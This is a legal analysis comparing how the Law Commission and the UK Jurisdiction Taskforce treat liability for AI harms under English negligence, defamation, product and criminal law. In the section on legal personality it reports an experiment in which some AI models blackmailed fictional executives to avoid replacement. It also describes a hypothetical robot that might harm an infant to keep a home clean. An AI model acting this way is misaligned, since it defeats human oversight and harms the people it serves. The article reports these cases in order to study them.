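# Liability for AI harms in English law: the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce and the Law Commission compared

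## The two bodies, their documents and the legal terms they share

England and Wales have no general statute on liability for harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. A patient whose tumour a diagnostic system misses, or a firm that loses money on a system's bad price forecast, must rely on the law that covers any other loss: contract, the law of civil wrongs, and a 1987 statute on defective products. Most of this is common law, which judges develop case by case, and they have heard hardly any cases about AI yet. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems at length but does not cover private claims for compensation, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed separate directive on AI liability, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026).

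Two bodies have tried to work out in advance how English law will deal with harm caused by AI. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform to government, published its discussion paper *AI and the Law* on 31 July 2025. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. Comparing the two documents takes some care, because the Law Commission was looking for law that might need changing, while the Taskforce was describing the law as it stands.

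### What each body can do

Parliament created the Law Commission through the Law Commissions Act 1965 to keep the law of England and Wales under review. A senior judge chairs it. The Ministry of Justice sponsors it, but it reaches its recommendations independently. It has less freedom to choose its subjects. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, decides the final contents of each work programme, and government departments can refer further projects, as the Law Commission's *About us* explains.

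The Law Commission's *Over half a century of legal expertise and cutting-edge law reform* (2025) describes the set procedure for a full project. The Commission's lawyers research an area, publish a consultation paper with the problems and some possible solutions, collect responses, and then send recommendations to Government and Parliament, with draft legislation where appropriate. The recommendations change the law only if Parliament legislates. For example, the Commission's work on self-driving vehicles led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The discussion paper on AI is not part of this procedure. It is deliberately short and general, and contains no proposals for reform.

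The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has no statutory basis. It describes itself as an industry-led initiative to promote English law for technology and digital innovation. It is part of LawtechUK, a programme funded by a Ministry of Justice grant and run by two outside organisations, CodeBase and Legal Geek. The Taskforce gives 2020 as its founding year, but it published its first legal statement in November 2019. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and its members include other judges, barristers and City solicitors.

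The Taskforce's main product is the legal statement, which aims to give the best possible answers to open questions about how English law applies to a new technology. A statement binds no court, and the Taskforce offers no view on where the law needs reform, as Pinsent Masons (2026) noted when the AI draft came out. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the AI statement, said at its launch, "We deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be", the Law Gazette reported. A judge deciding a new point without precedent may well still find a statement persuasive because of its authors' standing. However, the Taskforce exists partly to encourage businesses to choose English law, and its conclusions that English law is adequate should be read with that in mind.

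### The cryptoassets precedent

Both bodies have previously worked on whether English law treats a cryptoasset such as bitcoin as property. The answer was unclear in 2019, and it matters when an owner wants to recover bitcoin from a thief or a liquidator wants to share it among creditors. The law recognised two kinds of personal property. One was things a person can physically possess, and the other was rights a person can enforce by suing. Bitcoin does not fit neatly into either, but the Taskforce's statement of November 2019 concluded that cryptoassets could be property.

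English judges later adopted the Taskforce's work on cryptoassets, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). In 2023 the Court of Appeal decided *Tulip v Bitcoin Association* without challenging the idea that bitcoin was property, though that was not the central issue, as Clyde & Co's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) points out. Later that year, the Law Commission's report on digital assets accepted that the common law had already moved and recommended a targeted statute to confirm the position. The Commission published a draft bill in July 2024, and the resulting Act received Royal Assent and became law on 2 December 2025.

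The Act deliberately does very little. Under its key provision, a thing is not prevented from being property merely because it fits neither of the traditional categories. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025) presents this as following recent case law and removing the doubt left by the lack of a definitive ruling from a higher court. The courts still have to decide the limits of the new category.

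About six years passed between the Taskforce's 2019 statement and the statute, which confirmed what judges were already doing. The statement also covered smart contracts, which are agreements that computer code carries out in whole or in part, but the Law Commission concluded that existing law needed no reform to deal with them.

### From subcommittee to final Statement

The two bodies' work on AI overlapped. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* (Whittaker, 2026) dates the Taskforce's start to December 2024, when it set up a subcommittee on liability for AI harms. Tom Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, sat in the expert group that advised on the Statement. The New Law Journal's *Closing the tech gap* (2025) reports Vos telling a conference in March 2025 that work would begin "immediately". The Law Commission's discussion paper came out while the Taskforce was at work but had not yet shown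 a draft to anyone outside. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that on the same day, 31 July 2025, the Commission announced that it would review whether the statute on defective products should cover pure software.

The Taskforce opened consultation on the draft Statement on 14 January 2026, held an online event on 27 January and accepted written responses until 13 February. The draft had more than 80 pages and the final version of 7 July had 130. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the Taskforce broadly kept its earlier positions, but added material on causation and on claimants who are partly at fault, and recast its treatment of defamation.

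The two bodies appear to have no formal division of work on AI. The discussion paper does not mention the Taskforce. The Statement records the Commission's plan to review product liability, but HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* (2026) noted that the draft did not refer to the Commission's suggestion that some AI systems might one day have legal personality.

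The stronger connection is through people. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the discussion paper, was on secondment from the law firm Steptoe. He later joined the expert group that advised the Statement's six drafters, who included Lavy and Munden. Sarah Green, a former Law Commissioner for commercial and common law, joined it too. The Commission's endnotes, in turn, cite work by three of the eventual drafters (Lavy, Iain Munro and Jacob Turner) and by two members of the expert group, Whittaker and Ryan Abbott, whose book the Commission cites for the meaning of autonomy. Because the two documents draw on the same small circle of specialists, their agreement counts for somewhat less than it would if they had no such connections.

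### What each document covers

The discussion paper covers a wide range of law in 23 pages of text. On private law, the Law Commission concentrates on negligence and long supply chains. On criminal law, it considers offences that require knowledge or recklessness. It also discusses public authorities, which must take account of relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. An official deciding on a spousal visa should consider the applicant's relationship and disregard their hair colour, but if an AI system makes the decision, it may be impossible to check that the system did the same. The paper also covers data protection, copyright and bias in training data. The Commission's stated purpose was to raise awareness and take a step towards identifying the areas most in need of reform.

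The Statement is several times as long and much narrower. It covers only private law, under which one person sues another, and it concentrates on harm that nobody set out to cause. The Taskforce's reason for leaving deliberate harm aside, as SCL reports it, is that English law generally has ways of reaching deliberate wrongdoers already, and that their use of AI as a tool is unlikely to change the analysis. Within those limits the drafters deal with:

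- negligence, including the liability of professionals
- vicarious liability, such as an employer's liability for wrongs an employee commits
- product liability
- false statements, including defamation and deceit

Whittaker lists what the Taskforce expressly left out of its draft: the economic torts (wrongs such as inducing someone to break a contract), competition claims, intellectual property, data protection, the use of AI by public authorities, and the formation of contracts by AI. The draft also did not cover criminal or regulatory law. The Taskforce defended these omissions by saying that private law liability was "more pressing" and should not wait for a wider study, a passage highlighted in Wiggin's *AI and legal liability*.

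In one of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more investment and starts making them, without any employee knowing. The Commission considers whether the company has committed an offence under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. The offence requires the company to have misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and the Commission thinks either might be hard to prove. Investors who want to know whether they can sue the company for their losses would have to turn to the Statement instead.

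### Two definitions of AI

Neither body tried to settle what intelligence is. The Law Commission took its definition of AI from an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The OECD adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

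The Commission organised much of its legal discussion around two properties of AI systems, autonomy and adaptiveness. Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. Adaptiveness is its ability to learn, and so to change its outputs over time. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go, had both. It chose its own moves and found strategies that nobody had taught it, including one that baffled expert observers until it proved effective later in the game. Older rule-based programs, whose developers supply all the rules, are far more predictable.

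The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that it can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. According to HSF Kramer, the draft gives three features of autonomy: the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning in between is opaque, and the user has limited ability to control the output. The Taskforce asked consultees whether the definition was appropriate and kept it in the final version.

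The two documents therefore use "autonomy" differently. For the Law Commission, a system is more autonomous the less humans are involved, and opacity is a separate problem. For the Taskforce, autonomy is what makes something AI, and opacity is one sign of it. If a solicitor asks a chatbot a single question and checks the answer, the chatbot has hardly any autonomy in the Commission's sense, since a person starts the task and reviews the result. It is plainly autonomous in the Taskforce's sense, because nobody fixed in advance what it would write. The Taskforce's test does not include adaptiveness, so a model that stopped learning before it went on sale still qualifies as AI.

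I would not expect much to turn on this in court.

The Statement has no legal force, so its definition only identifies the technology it discusses. A statute that attached liability to "AI" would need a more precise definition.

### Contract, tort and negligence

Civil liability has two main sources. People can take on responsibilities voluntarily, mainly by contract, or the law can impose them, mainly through tort (the law of civil wrongs).

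In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnostic system, a foundation model developer, meaning a firm that trains a general-purpose model on which others build, gives a software company access to its model. The software company adapts the model to read scans and supplies the resulting system to a healthcare provider. Each firm has a contract with the next, and they can negotiate promises about accuracy, who compensates whom, and caps on damages. The Taskforce expects contracts like these to settle most questions of liability between businesses. But the patient has no contract with the model developer or the software company, so a patient who wants to sue either of them over a misread scan would usually claim in negligence.

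A claimant in negligence has to establish four things, on the balance of probabilities:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person in the same position.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach.
- **Foreseeability:** the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence.

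A duty of care is rarely disputed in a familiar relationship such as doctor and patient. In a new one, the courts reason by analogy from earlier cases. The classic example is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer could owe a duty to the woman who drank it, although she had no contract with him. Purely financial loss is harder to recover, because the claimant normally has to show a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. In every case the defendant must be a person or organisation that the law recognises, which an AI system is not.

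## AI is not a legal person: who answers for what it does

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Human beings and companies have it in English law. The Law Commission and the Taskforce agree that no AI system has it today, so a patient cannot sue a diagnostic system and a prosecutor cannot charge one.

The Taskforce starts from the premise that AI is not a legal person, as HSF Kramer noted of the draft, and works out which people and companies are liable instead. The Law Commission ends its discussion paper by asking whether the law should change. The Taskforce's draft Statement left that question out, and Mishcon de Reya's list of the main additions to the final version does not include it.

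### Should an AI system become a legal person?

Lawmakers can give legal personality to more or less anything. Temples in India have a form of it, and New Zealand gave it to a river in 2017. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, which commonly includes owning property, making contracts and going to court. The bundle can vary; for example, a company has some of the rights of a human being but not others.

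In February of that year the European Parliament passed a resolution stating that the autonomy of robots raised the question of whether they needed a new category of legal personality. A group of experts in AI and other fields replied with an open letter, which had 285 signatories by July 2025. They called the idea ethically and legally inappropriate, partly because a company has human beings to direct it and a robot might not. The European Union did not pursue the idea. Academic lawyers had been discussing it since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences.

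The discussion paper divides the subject of legal personality for AI into three questions: what the reasons for and against it are, which systems would qualify, and what rights and duties they would have.

The main argument for giving AI systems legal personality is that it could fill liability gaps, where an AI system causes harm and no natural or legal person is liable. The Law Commission expects gaps to be more likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, because these are harder to predict and control. The Taskforce, by contrast, thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own, according to Pinsent Masons. However, A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law of tort develops. Both bodies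 therefore think gaps are possible, but they differ on how concerned to be.

Legal personality would let a patient sue a diagnostic system, but if the system owned nothing, the patient would get nothing even if a court awarded £2 million. The Commission includes the difficulty of letting AI systems hold money and assets among its reasons against granting them personality. Parliament could require developers to fund or insure their systems, but developers would then be paying anyway, and it would be simpler to make them or their insurers directly liable. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already takes a similar approach to self-driving cars. The insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and the car does not need legal personality for this to work.

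Another argument for legal personality is that developers might innovate more if the law separated them from liability for their systems. This is very close to the main objection, that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields". The system would owe whatever the developer no longer had to pay, and if the system had no money, the victim would bear the loss. Developers can already limit their exposure by putting a risky product in a subsidiary company, but English law requires the company to register, disclose its directors and anyone with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. The Commission thinks AI systems with owners would probably need similar rules.

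Innovation does not obviously depend on less liability. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, told an audience in Sydney that understanding where liability lies would play a significant part in giving other industries the confidence to adopt AI. A clear rule that developers are liable would provide that understanding just as well as a clear rule that they are not.

The Commission's remaining reason, which is the most speculative, is that AI systems would have an incentive to develop safely if they could themselves be liable. But a damages award can deter a system only if the prospect of losing money, or something else a court can take away, affects its behaviour. The discussion paper says elsewhere that current models do not understand their tasks in the way people do. It also describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let 16 models send emails inside a fictional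 business. Some of the models blackmailed fictional executives when they learned that they would be replaced, or when the company's objectives conflicted with their own, despite express instructions not to. So a threat to a system can change its behaviour, but in that experiment the change was for the worse.

Deciding which systems qualify would also be hard. Few people would want a spam filter to have legal personality, but an AI agent that plans and books a holiday is a less obvious case. Theorists have proposed autonomy, awareness and intentionality as thresholds. A court could hear evidence about how much a system does without human input, but there is no agreed test for whether it is aware. The Commission adds that AI persons would need identifiers, as people have names and national insurance numbers. A popular model runs as many copies at once, so a register would have to specify whether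 the legal person is the model, the product built on it or a single running copy.

The Commission does not find it clear that any present system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, though it expects the option to attract more attention as the technology improves. It also accepts that personality would not settle what counts as reasonable care by an AI system. A court judges a radiologist against other competent radiologists. A diagnostic system may be better than all of them at finding small tumours and still make mistakes that no radiologist would make, so a human standard could be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. Unless Parliament or the courts chose a standard, nobody could say whether the system had been negligent.

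### Employers and hospitals

An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, but the Taskforce rejects treating an AI system like an employee, even though the system does work for a business and the business profits from it. As Mishcon de Reya explains, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is neither a legal person nor liable.

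An employer is still vicariously liable for employees who misuse AI. If a radiologist accepts a system's finding of "no tumour" without looking at the scan, and a competent radiologist would have looked, the hospital is liable for the radiologist's negligence. The case is harder when the radiologist uses a suitable tool properly and the tool is wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that the defendant will then argue that relying on the tool was reasonable. If it was, the radiologist was not negligent, so the hospital is not vicariously liable.

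The final Statement deals with this case through non-delegable duties, which the draft had not discussed. Someone who owes an ordinary duty of care can often discharge it by choosing a competent contractor, but someone whose duty is non-delegable remains liable if the contractor is careless. The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust (the public body that runs a hospital) that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable to a patient harmed by a fault in the tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then ask the developer to share the cost under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

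This helps patients a good deal, but *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that such duties are rare. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a pupil was injured in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. *Provision of medical services to NHS patients by a third party* (Clinical Negligence Blog, 2021) lists some of the features the Supreme Court required. The claimant must be a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant performs its duty. Most people who lose money because of a company's AI system would not qualify.

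The *Woodland* test also requires that the defendant delegated part of its duty to a third party, and that the third party was negligent in carrying it out. Both requirements are hard to apply to AI. If the developer designed and tested its tool carefully and the tool still missed the tumour, there may be no negligence for the trust to answer for. Mishcon de Reya's summary of the Statement seems to go further than *Woodland*, because it describes the trust as likely to be liable wherever AI causes harm that the trust had a duty to prevent.

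It is also debatable whether a hospital that buys a tool has delegated anything. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a worker lost the sight of an eye when a defective metal tool splintered. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result in 1969 for employees, but not for patients. A trust could use *Davie* to argue that diagnostic software is equipment and that the trust's own staff still diagnose patients. The patient would reply that the software does part of the diagnosis itself, an argument that gets stronger the less the staff have to do.

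Which part of the NHS the patient sues also matters. In *JMH v Akramy* (2020), a patient suffered severe brain injuries after allegedly negligent treatment at an out-of-hours clinic run by a private company. Deka Chambers' *Outsourcing of NHS services* (2020) reports that the High Court found that the Primary Care Trust, the local body then responsible for arranging such services, had no non-delegable duty. A patient harmed by an AI system at a privately run clinic could face the same obstacle.

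A trust that has to pay cannot always pass the cost on. Under the 1978 Act, it can claim only from someone who is also liable to the patient for the same damage, and a developer who was not negligent may not be liable. Clyde & Co therefore advises healthcare providers to negotiate indemnities (contractual promises to cover such losses) before they buy AI tools.

### Investor messages and the criminal law

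Some wrongs depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which lawyers call the mental element. This element is harder to apply when a machine does the work. In the discussion paper's example of the company whose AI system learned to send investors false statements about its products, nobody read the messages before they went out.

Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, the prosecution must prove both that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement and that it intended the statement to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements, or was reckless about whether it would. The second element should be easy to prove, because one of the system's purposes was to persuade people to invest. It is harder to prove what the company knew about whether the statements were true.

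A company has no mind, so the law attributes to it the knowledge of certain people who work for it. At common law, these people must represent the company's "directing mind and will". A 2023 statute added senior managers for certain economic crimes, and a bill before Parliament in July 2025 would have extended this to all offences. These changes widen the group whose knowledge counts, but in the Law Commission's example nobody in that group knew anything. The separate offence of failing to prevent fraud has the same limitation, because it requires an employee or other associated person to have committed fraud.

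Recklessness is more promising for the prosecution. It requires that the company was aware of a risk that the statements would be false and took that risk unreasonably. The Commission has doubts because the company did not know about any particular statement and may have thought false ones highly unlikely.

This may be too generous to the company. The discussion paper says, when warning lawyers about invented cases, that AI systems are well known to make things up. Directors who put such a system in sole charge of investor messages would struggle to convince a jury that it had never occurred to them that it might make false statements. Their better argument would be that they tested the system thoroughly and that the remaining risk was reasonable to take. That argument would be much weaker after the first investor complained. One academic the Commission cites, M Dsouza, thinks criminal law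 already has the resources to cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

If the prosecution cannot prove knowledge or recklessness, there is no offence under section 89, although investors have lost money because of false statements.

### The investors' civil claims

Investors could still sue the company for negligent misstatement without having to show that anyone knew the statements were false. But they would first have to show that the statements were the company's. The Law Commission assumed this in its criminal example. The Taskforce had to argue for it because, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes, there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf.

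In the Taskforce's view, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presented it as speaking with its authority, for example by putting it on the company website. The investors would then have to show that the company was careless. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that the Taskforce would look for carelessness in the decisions about design, testing and deployment that allowed the false output. Letting a system write to investors with no checks looks like a careless decision. The investors could therefore win damages even if a criminal court would acquit the company.

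The company might try to protect itself with a disclaimer. According to A&O Shearman, a provider that clearly labels output as AI-generated and states that nobody has reviewed it is less likely to be responsible for what the output says, though it may still be making an implied claim about how well it developed or tested the tool. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* similarly argues that the scope of a chatbot provider's duty will depend heavily on the provider's representations about what the chatbot can do. A disclaimer would be odd on a company's only channel of communication with its investors, because it would tell them not to rely on anything the company told them.

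Investors who contracted with the company itself may have an easier route under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Once they show that a false statement by the company led them into the contract and caused them loss, the company must prove that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. A company whose staff never read the messages would struggle to prove that it believed them, though the same ignorance might protect it under section 89.

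The tort of deceit is harder for investors to establish. It covers false statements that the defendant made without believing them to be true and intended others to act on. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce does not require a human to have reviewed each output, but does require enough human involvement in the parameters, objectives or deployment of the AI communication. Without that requirement, a literal reading of the tort could cover any company that sends out messages nobody has read, because nobody can believe a statement they do not know about. Recklessness about whether the output was true is also enough.

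In the example, much would depend on the instructions the company gave. If managers told the system to raise as much money as possible and said nothing about accuracy, investors could argue that the managers did not care whether the messages were true. If managers told it to use only approved figures and it invented others, the deceit claim would probably fail. The negligence claim might still succeed, because somebody should have checked that the system was following its instructions.

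### When the false statement is about someone else

Defamation protects reputation, so the investors in the example would have no claim for false statements about the company's own products. If the system instead learned to tell investors that a rival fund was about to collapse, the rival could sue without proving that anyone knew the statement was false. It would have to identify a publisher and show serious harm to its reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. The same issues arise for individuals. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Copilot chatbot presented a journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on.

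The Taskforce changed its approach to publishers between the draft and final versions of the Statement. The draft distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who pass on material by others and have more protection under statute. This distinction was hard to apply to AI, because it was unclear whether the maker of an autonomous system also creates what the system writes. Mishcon de Reya reports that the test in the final version is whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to meet this test if they reviewed the output before publication, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

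A business that has staff check its chatbot's output is therefore more exposed to a defamation claim, but the Taskforce also says that professionals who fail to oversee AI output are likely to be negligent. This conflict matters less for a company like the one in the example, because it chose to have the system write to investors, and a court could well find that it authorised the messages whether or not anyone read them. Checking the messages would at least give the company a chance to stop the false ones.

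The position of foundation model developers is less certain. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the Taskforce suggests that a developer that only licensed its model could still be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. They add that the Taskforce found it unclear how two statutory defences would apply. One of them, in section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, protects website operators when another person posted the statement, but there may be no such person when an AI system wrote it.

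## Negligence when nobody can explain or foresee the output

An AI system can cause harm that its makers did not intend, did not predict and cannot explain. Every possible defendant may then have a good answer to the victim's negligence claim. The Law Commission calls this a liability gap, where "no natural or legal person is liable".

The Commission cautions that autonomy and adaptiveness make gaps possible but do not guarantee them. It adds that a gap may be acceptable, because the law also leaves some harm caused by people uncompensated. For example, a pedestrian hit by a driver who has a heart attack without warning has no claim in negligence, because the driver was not careless. The Commission therefore thinks the crucial question is whether a gap is unsatisfactory, given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

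### A robot injures an infant

The Law Commission illustrates the problem with an imaginary domestic robot that cleans and does minor maintenance without anyone directing it. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. They followed every applicable standard, and it hurt nobody in a very large number of tests. Then one of the robots injures an infant while cleaning a customer's home, and nobody knows why. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or it may have worked out that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

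The family must first show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. They have to identify something the company did carelessly and show that doing it properly would have prevented the injury. Showing that there would have been no injury if the company had never sold the robot is not enough. Suppose they complain that the company never tested the robot around crawling infants. Those tests might well have exposed the problem if the robot mistook the infant for rubbish, but might not have if it was trying to prevent a mess. The family cannot easily prove their case without knowing which of these happened.

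The Taskforce accepts that opacity can make causation hard to prove, but it thinks the but-for test will usually work. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. For example, if the company carelessly left out a sensor that would have stopped the robot on contact with a person, the family would not need to know why the robot moved towards the infant.

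Where the reason does matter, the Taskforce suggests experiments. An expert could put the robot's software in a simulated living room with a crawling infant and run it 10,000 times, with and without an extra safeguard. If the robot hurt the infant in 50 runs without the safeguard and in none with it, the family would have good evidence that the safeguard would have prevented the injury. But the expert would need the software version that was running on the day of the injury, and a system that keeps learning may have changed since.

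Keeping poor records may not protect a company from liability. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to record or keep information contributed to the uncertainty, or could treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This helps the claimant only when better records would have resolved the uncertainty. The Law Commission points out that even a system's designers may be unable to say why it produced an output, and that the system's own explanation may be unreliable.

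### When several suppliers may be at fault

English law has two ways of relaxing the but-for test that could apply to AI. The Taskforce added one of them, "material contribution to damage", to the final Statement. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies when several parties in breach of duty each contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. Suppose three firms each carelessly made the robot worse at recognising infants, and any two of their errors together would have caused the injury. Each firm could argue that the infant would have been hurt even without its own error, but a court could still hold each of them liable for materially contributing to the injury. Courts already use this approach in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a more general principle.

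A family who cannot show that a particular firm's error contributed at all cannot rely on material contribution, and would need the exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). That case concerned mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not tell which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that the claimants needed to show only that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

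As an illustration, suppose that three suppliers were all careless, that one of them must have caused the robot's fault, and that each is one-third likely to be the one. A claimant has to show that a defendant is more likely than not to have caused the harm, so the family would lose against all three. Under *Fairchild* they could win against all three, because each supplier increased the risk. If the court also followed *Barker v Corus* (2006), which made each defendant liable only for its share of the risk, a £300,000 award would mean £100,000 from each. (Parliament reversed *Barker*, but only for mesothelioma.)

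The courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow. A&O Shearman notes that they have not applied it outside personal injury, so investors who lost money because of an AI system could not count on it, although the Taskforce records an argument for extending it. It does not cover every personal injury either. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but there were four other possible causes, and the House of Lords refused to relax the ordinary test for causation. The Lords left *Wilsher* standing in *Fairchild*, and in *Barker* they required the possible causes to work in the same way. The three suppliers would argue that mislabelled training images, a badly trained model and faulty control software work in different ways.

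The family would also have to show that proof was impossible, as it was for the asbestos workers, and not just expensive. They could point to Anthropic's statement about large language models, quoted by the Law Commission, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". That is closer to a limit of scientific knowledge than a lost log file is. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why either approach could not apply to AI. No English court has yet had to decide. Neither approach would help the family if the company took reasonable care.

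### Did the robot break the chain?

A defendant who was careless can still argue that something else intervened and became the real cause of the harm. The Law Commission thinks companies might make this argument about an AI system's unpredicted output. The usual intervening causes are natural events, such as floods, and the acts of other people. The draft Statement accepted that a foundation model's output does not fit neatly into either group.

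The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its response to the draft, agreed but warned of a "justice gap". Injured people would have nobody to claim from if a court decided that a system's learning of new behaviour broke the chain between the developer's decisions and the harm. The association wanted the Taskforce to flag the need for an oversight mechanism in case this happened.

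The robot's makers should find it difficult to argue that its learning was an intervening cause. The Commission describes an intervening cause as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct, and a robot learns after sale because somebody designed it to. The makers would have a stronger case if the customer had deliberately trained the robot to do something dangerous. In Whittaker's summary of the Statement, developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use) will usually escape liability when somebody else deliberately misuses a system, except where the danger was obvious. They are likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable.

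### Foreseeable, but perhaps not careless

The robot's makers would argue that they could not have foreseen an injury that never occurred in testing. The Law Commission thinks this argument would probably fail, noting that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". A very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the defendant does not have to foresee exactly how the harm comes about. It is enough that the makers could have foreseen that a robot sharing rooms with an infant might hurt the infant somehow.

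On this reasoning, the Taskforce's exception for unforeseeable harm would rarely apply, at least where a machine physically injures someone it works near. The Commission itself asks whether the reasoning would make every harm from an unpredictable AI system foreseeable. That would go too far for a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses, because its developer may not have foreseen the use, let alone the injury.

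The family's main difficulty is proving breach. The law requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and the makers appear to have taken them. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. The club could have foreseen this, because a few balls had left the ground before, but the House of Lords held that the risk was so small that the club had not been negligent. The robot's makers could argue that the risk was similarly small, because the machine had never hurt anyone in testing. The family would need to find a reasonable precaution the makers had missed, such as a cheap contact sensor that competing robots had.

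Whittaker's summary of developers as "likely to be liable" for autonomous harm does not change this, because it concerns causation. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce does not generally expect people in the supply chain to be liable to those they have no contract with, unless they were negligent or deliberately at fault. If the makers were careful, the negligence claim fails even though their product injured an infant, leaving a liability gap unless another kind of claim fills it. This family may have such a claim, because the robot is a physical product and the 1987 statute on defective products does not require proof of fault.

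The makers' position would also get worse after the first accident, because they would then know about the danger. A reasonable company would investigate it and might have to warn customers or change the software. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a developer who has sent out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. This could discourage companies from issuing updates, but A&O Shearman doubts it will, because failing to fix a known fault makes both an injury and a finding of breach more likely.

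### Who owes a duty in a long supply chain?

The robot example treats the makers as a group, but building an AI system can involve many firms. The Law Commission lists separate stages for collecting data, training the model, adapting it, building software around it, testing, release and monitoring. A different firm may handle each stage, possibly in a different country.

The Commission finds it unclear what duties each firm owes. In its example of a medical diagnostic system, the healthcare provider probably owes the patient a duty of care, but it may have used the system properly and had little influence over the design. The firm that prepared the data for adapting the model may have had much more influence, yet it is far removed from the patient. Courts consider both closeness to the victim and ability to prevent the harm, and here the defendant closest to the patient may not be the one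 best able to prevent the harm. Because *Donoghue v Stevenson* dealt with a distant manufacturer long ago, the Commission does not conclude that the existing law will fail.

The Taskforce is more definite. It says contract comes first and, where contract does not settle the matter, the risk falls most heavily on those who build or use AI for a particular purpose. According to A&O Shearman, the maker of a tool that reads scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to spot and to cause harm. A foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model, because other firms can use the model in so many ways.

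A developer could also be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it released a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do much more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. It still agrees that liability would be rare, since English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

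The user's own conduct can reduce the damages. Mishcon de Reya describes the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. The driver would probably recover less. An infant injured on the living room floor would not have their damages reduced on this ground.

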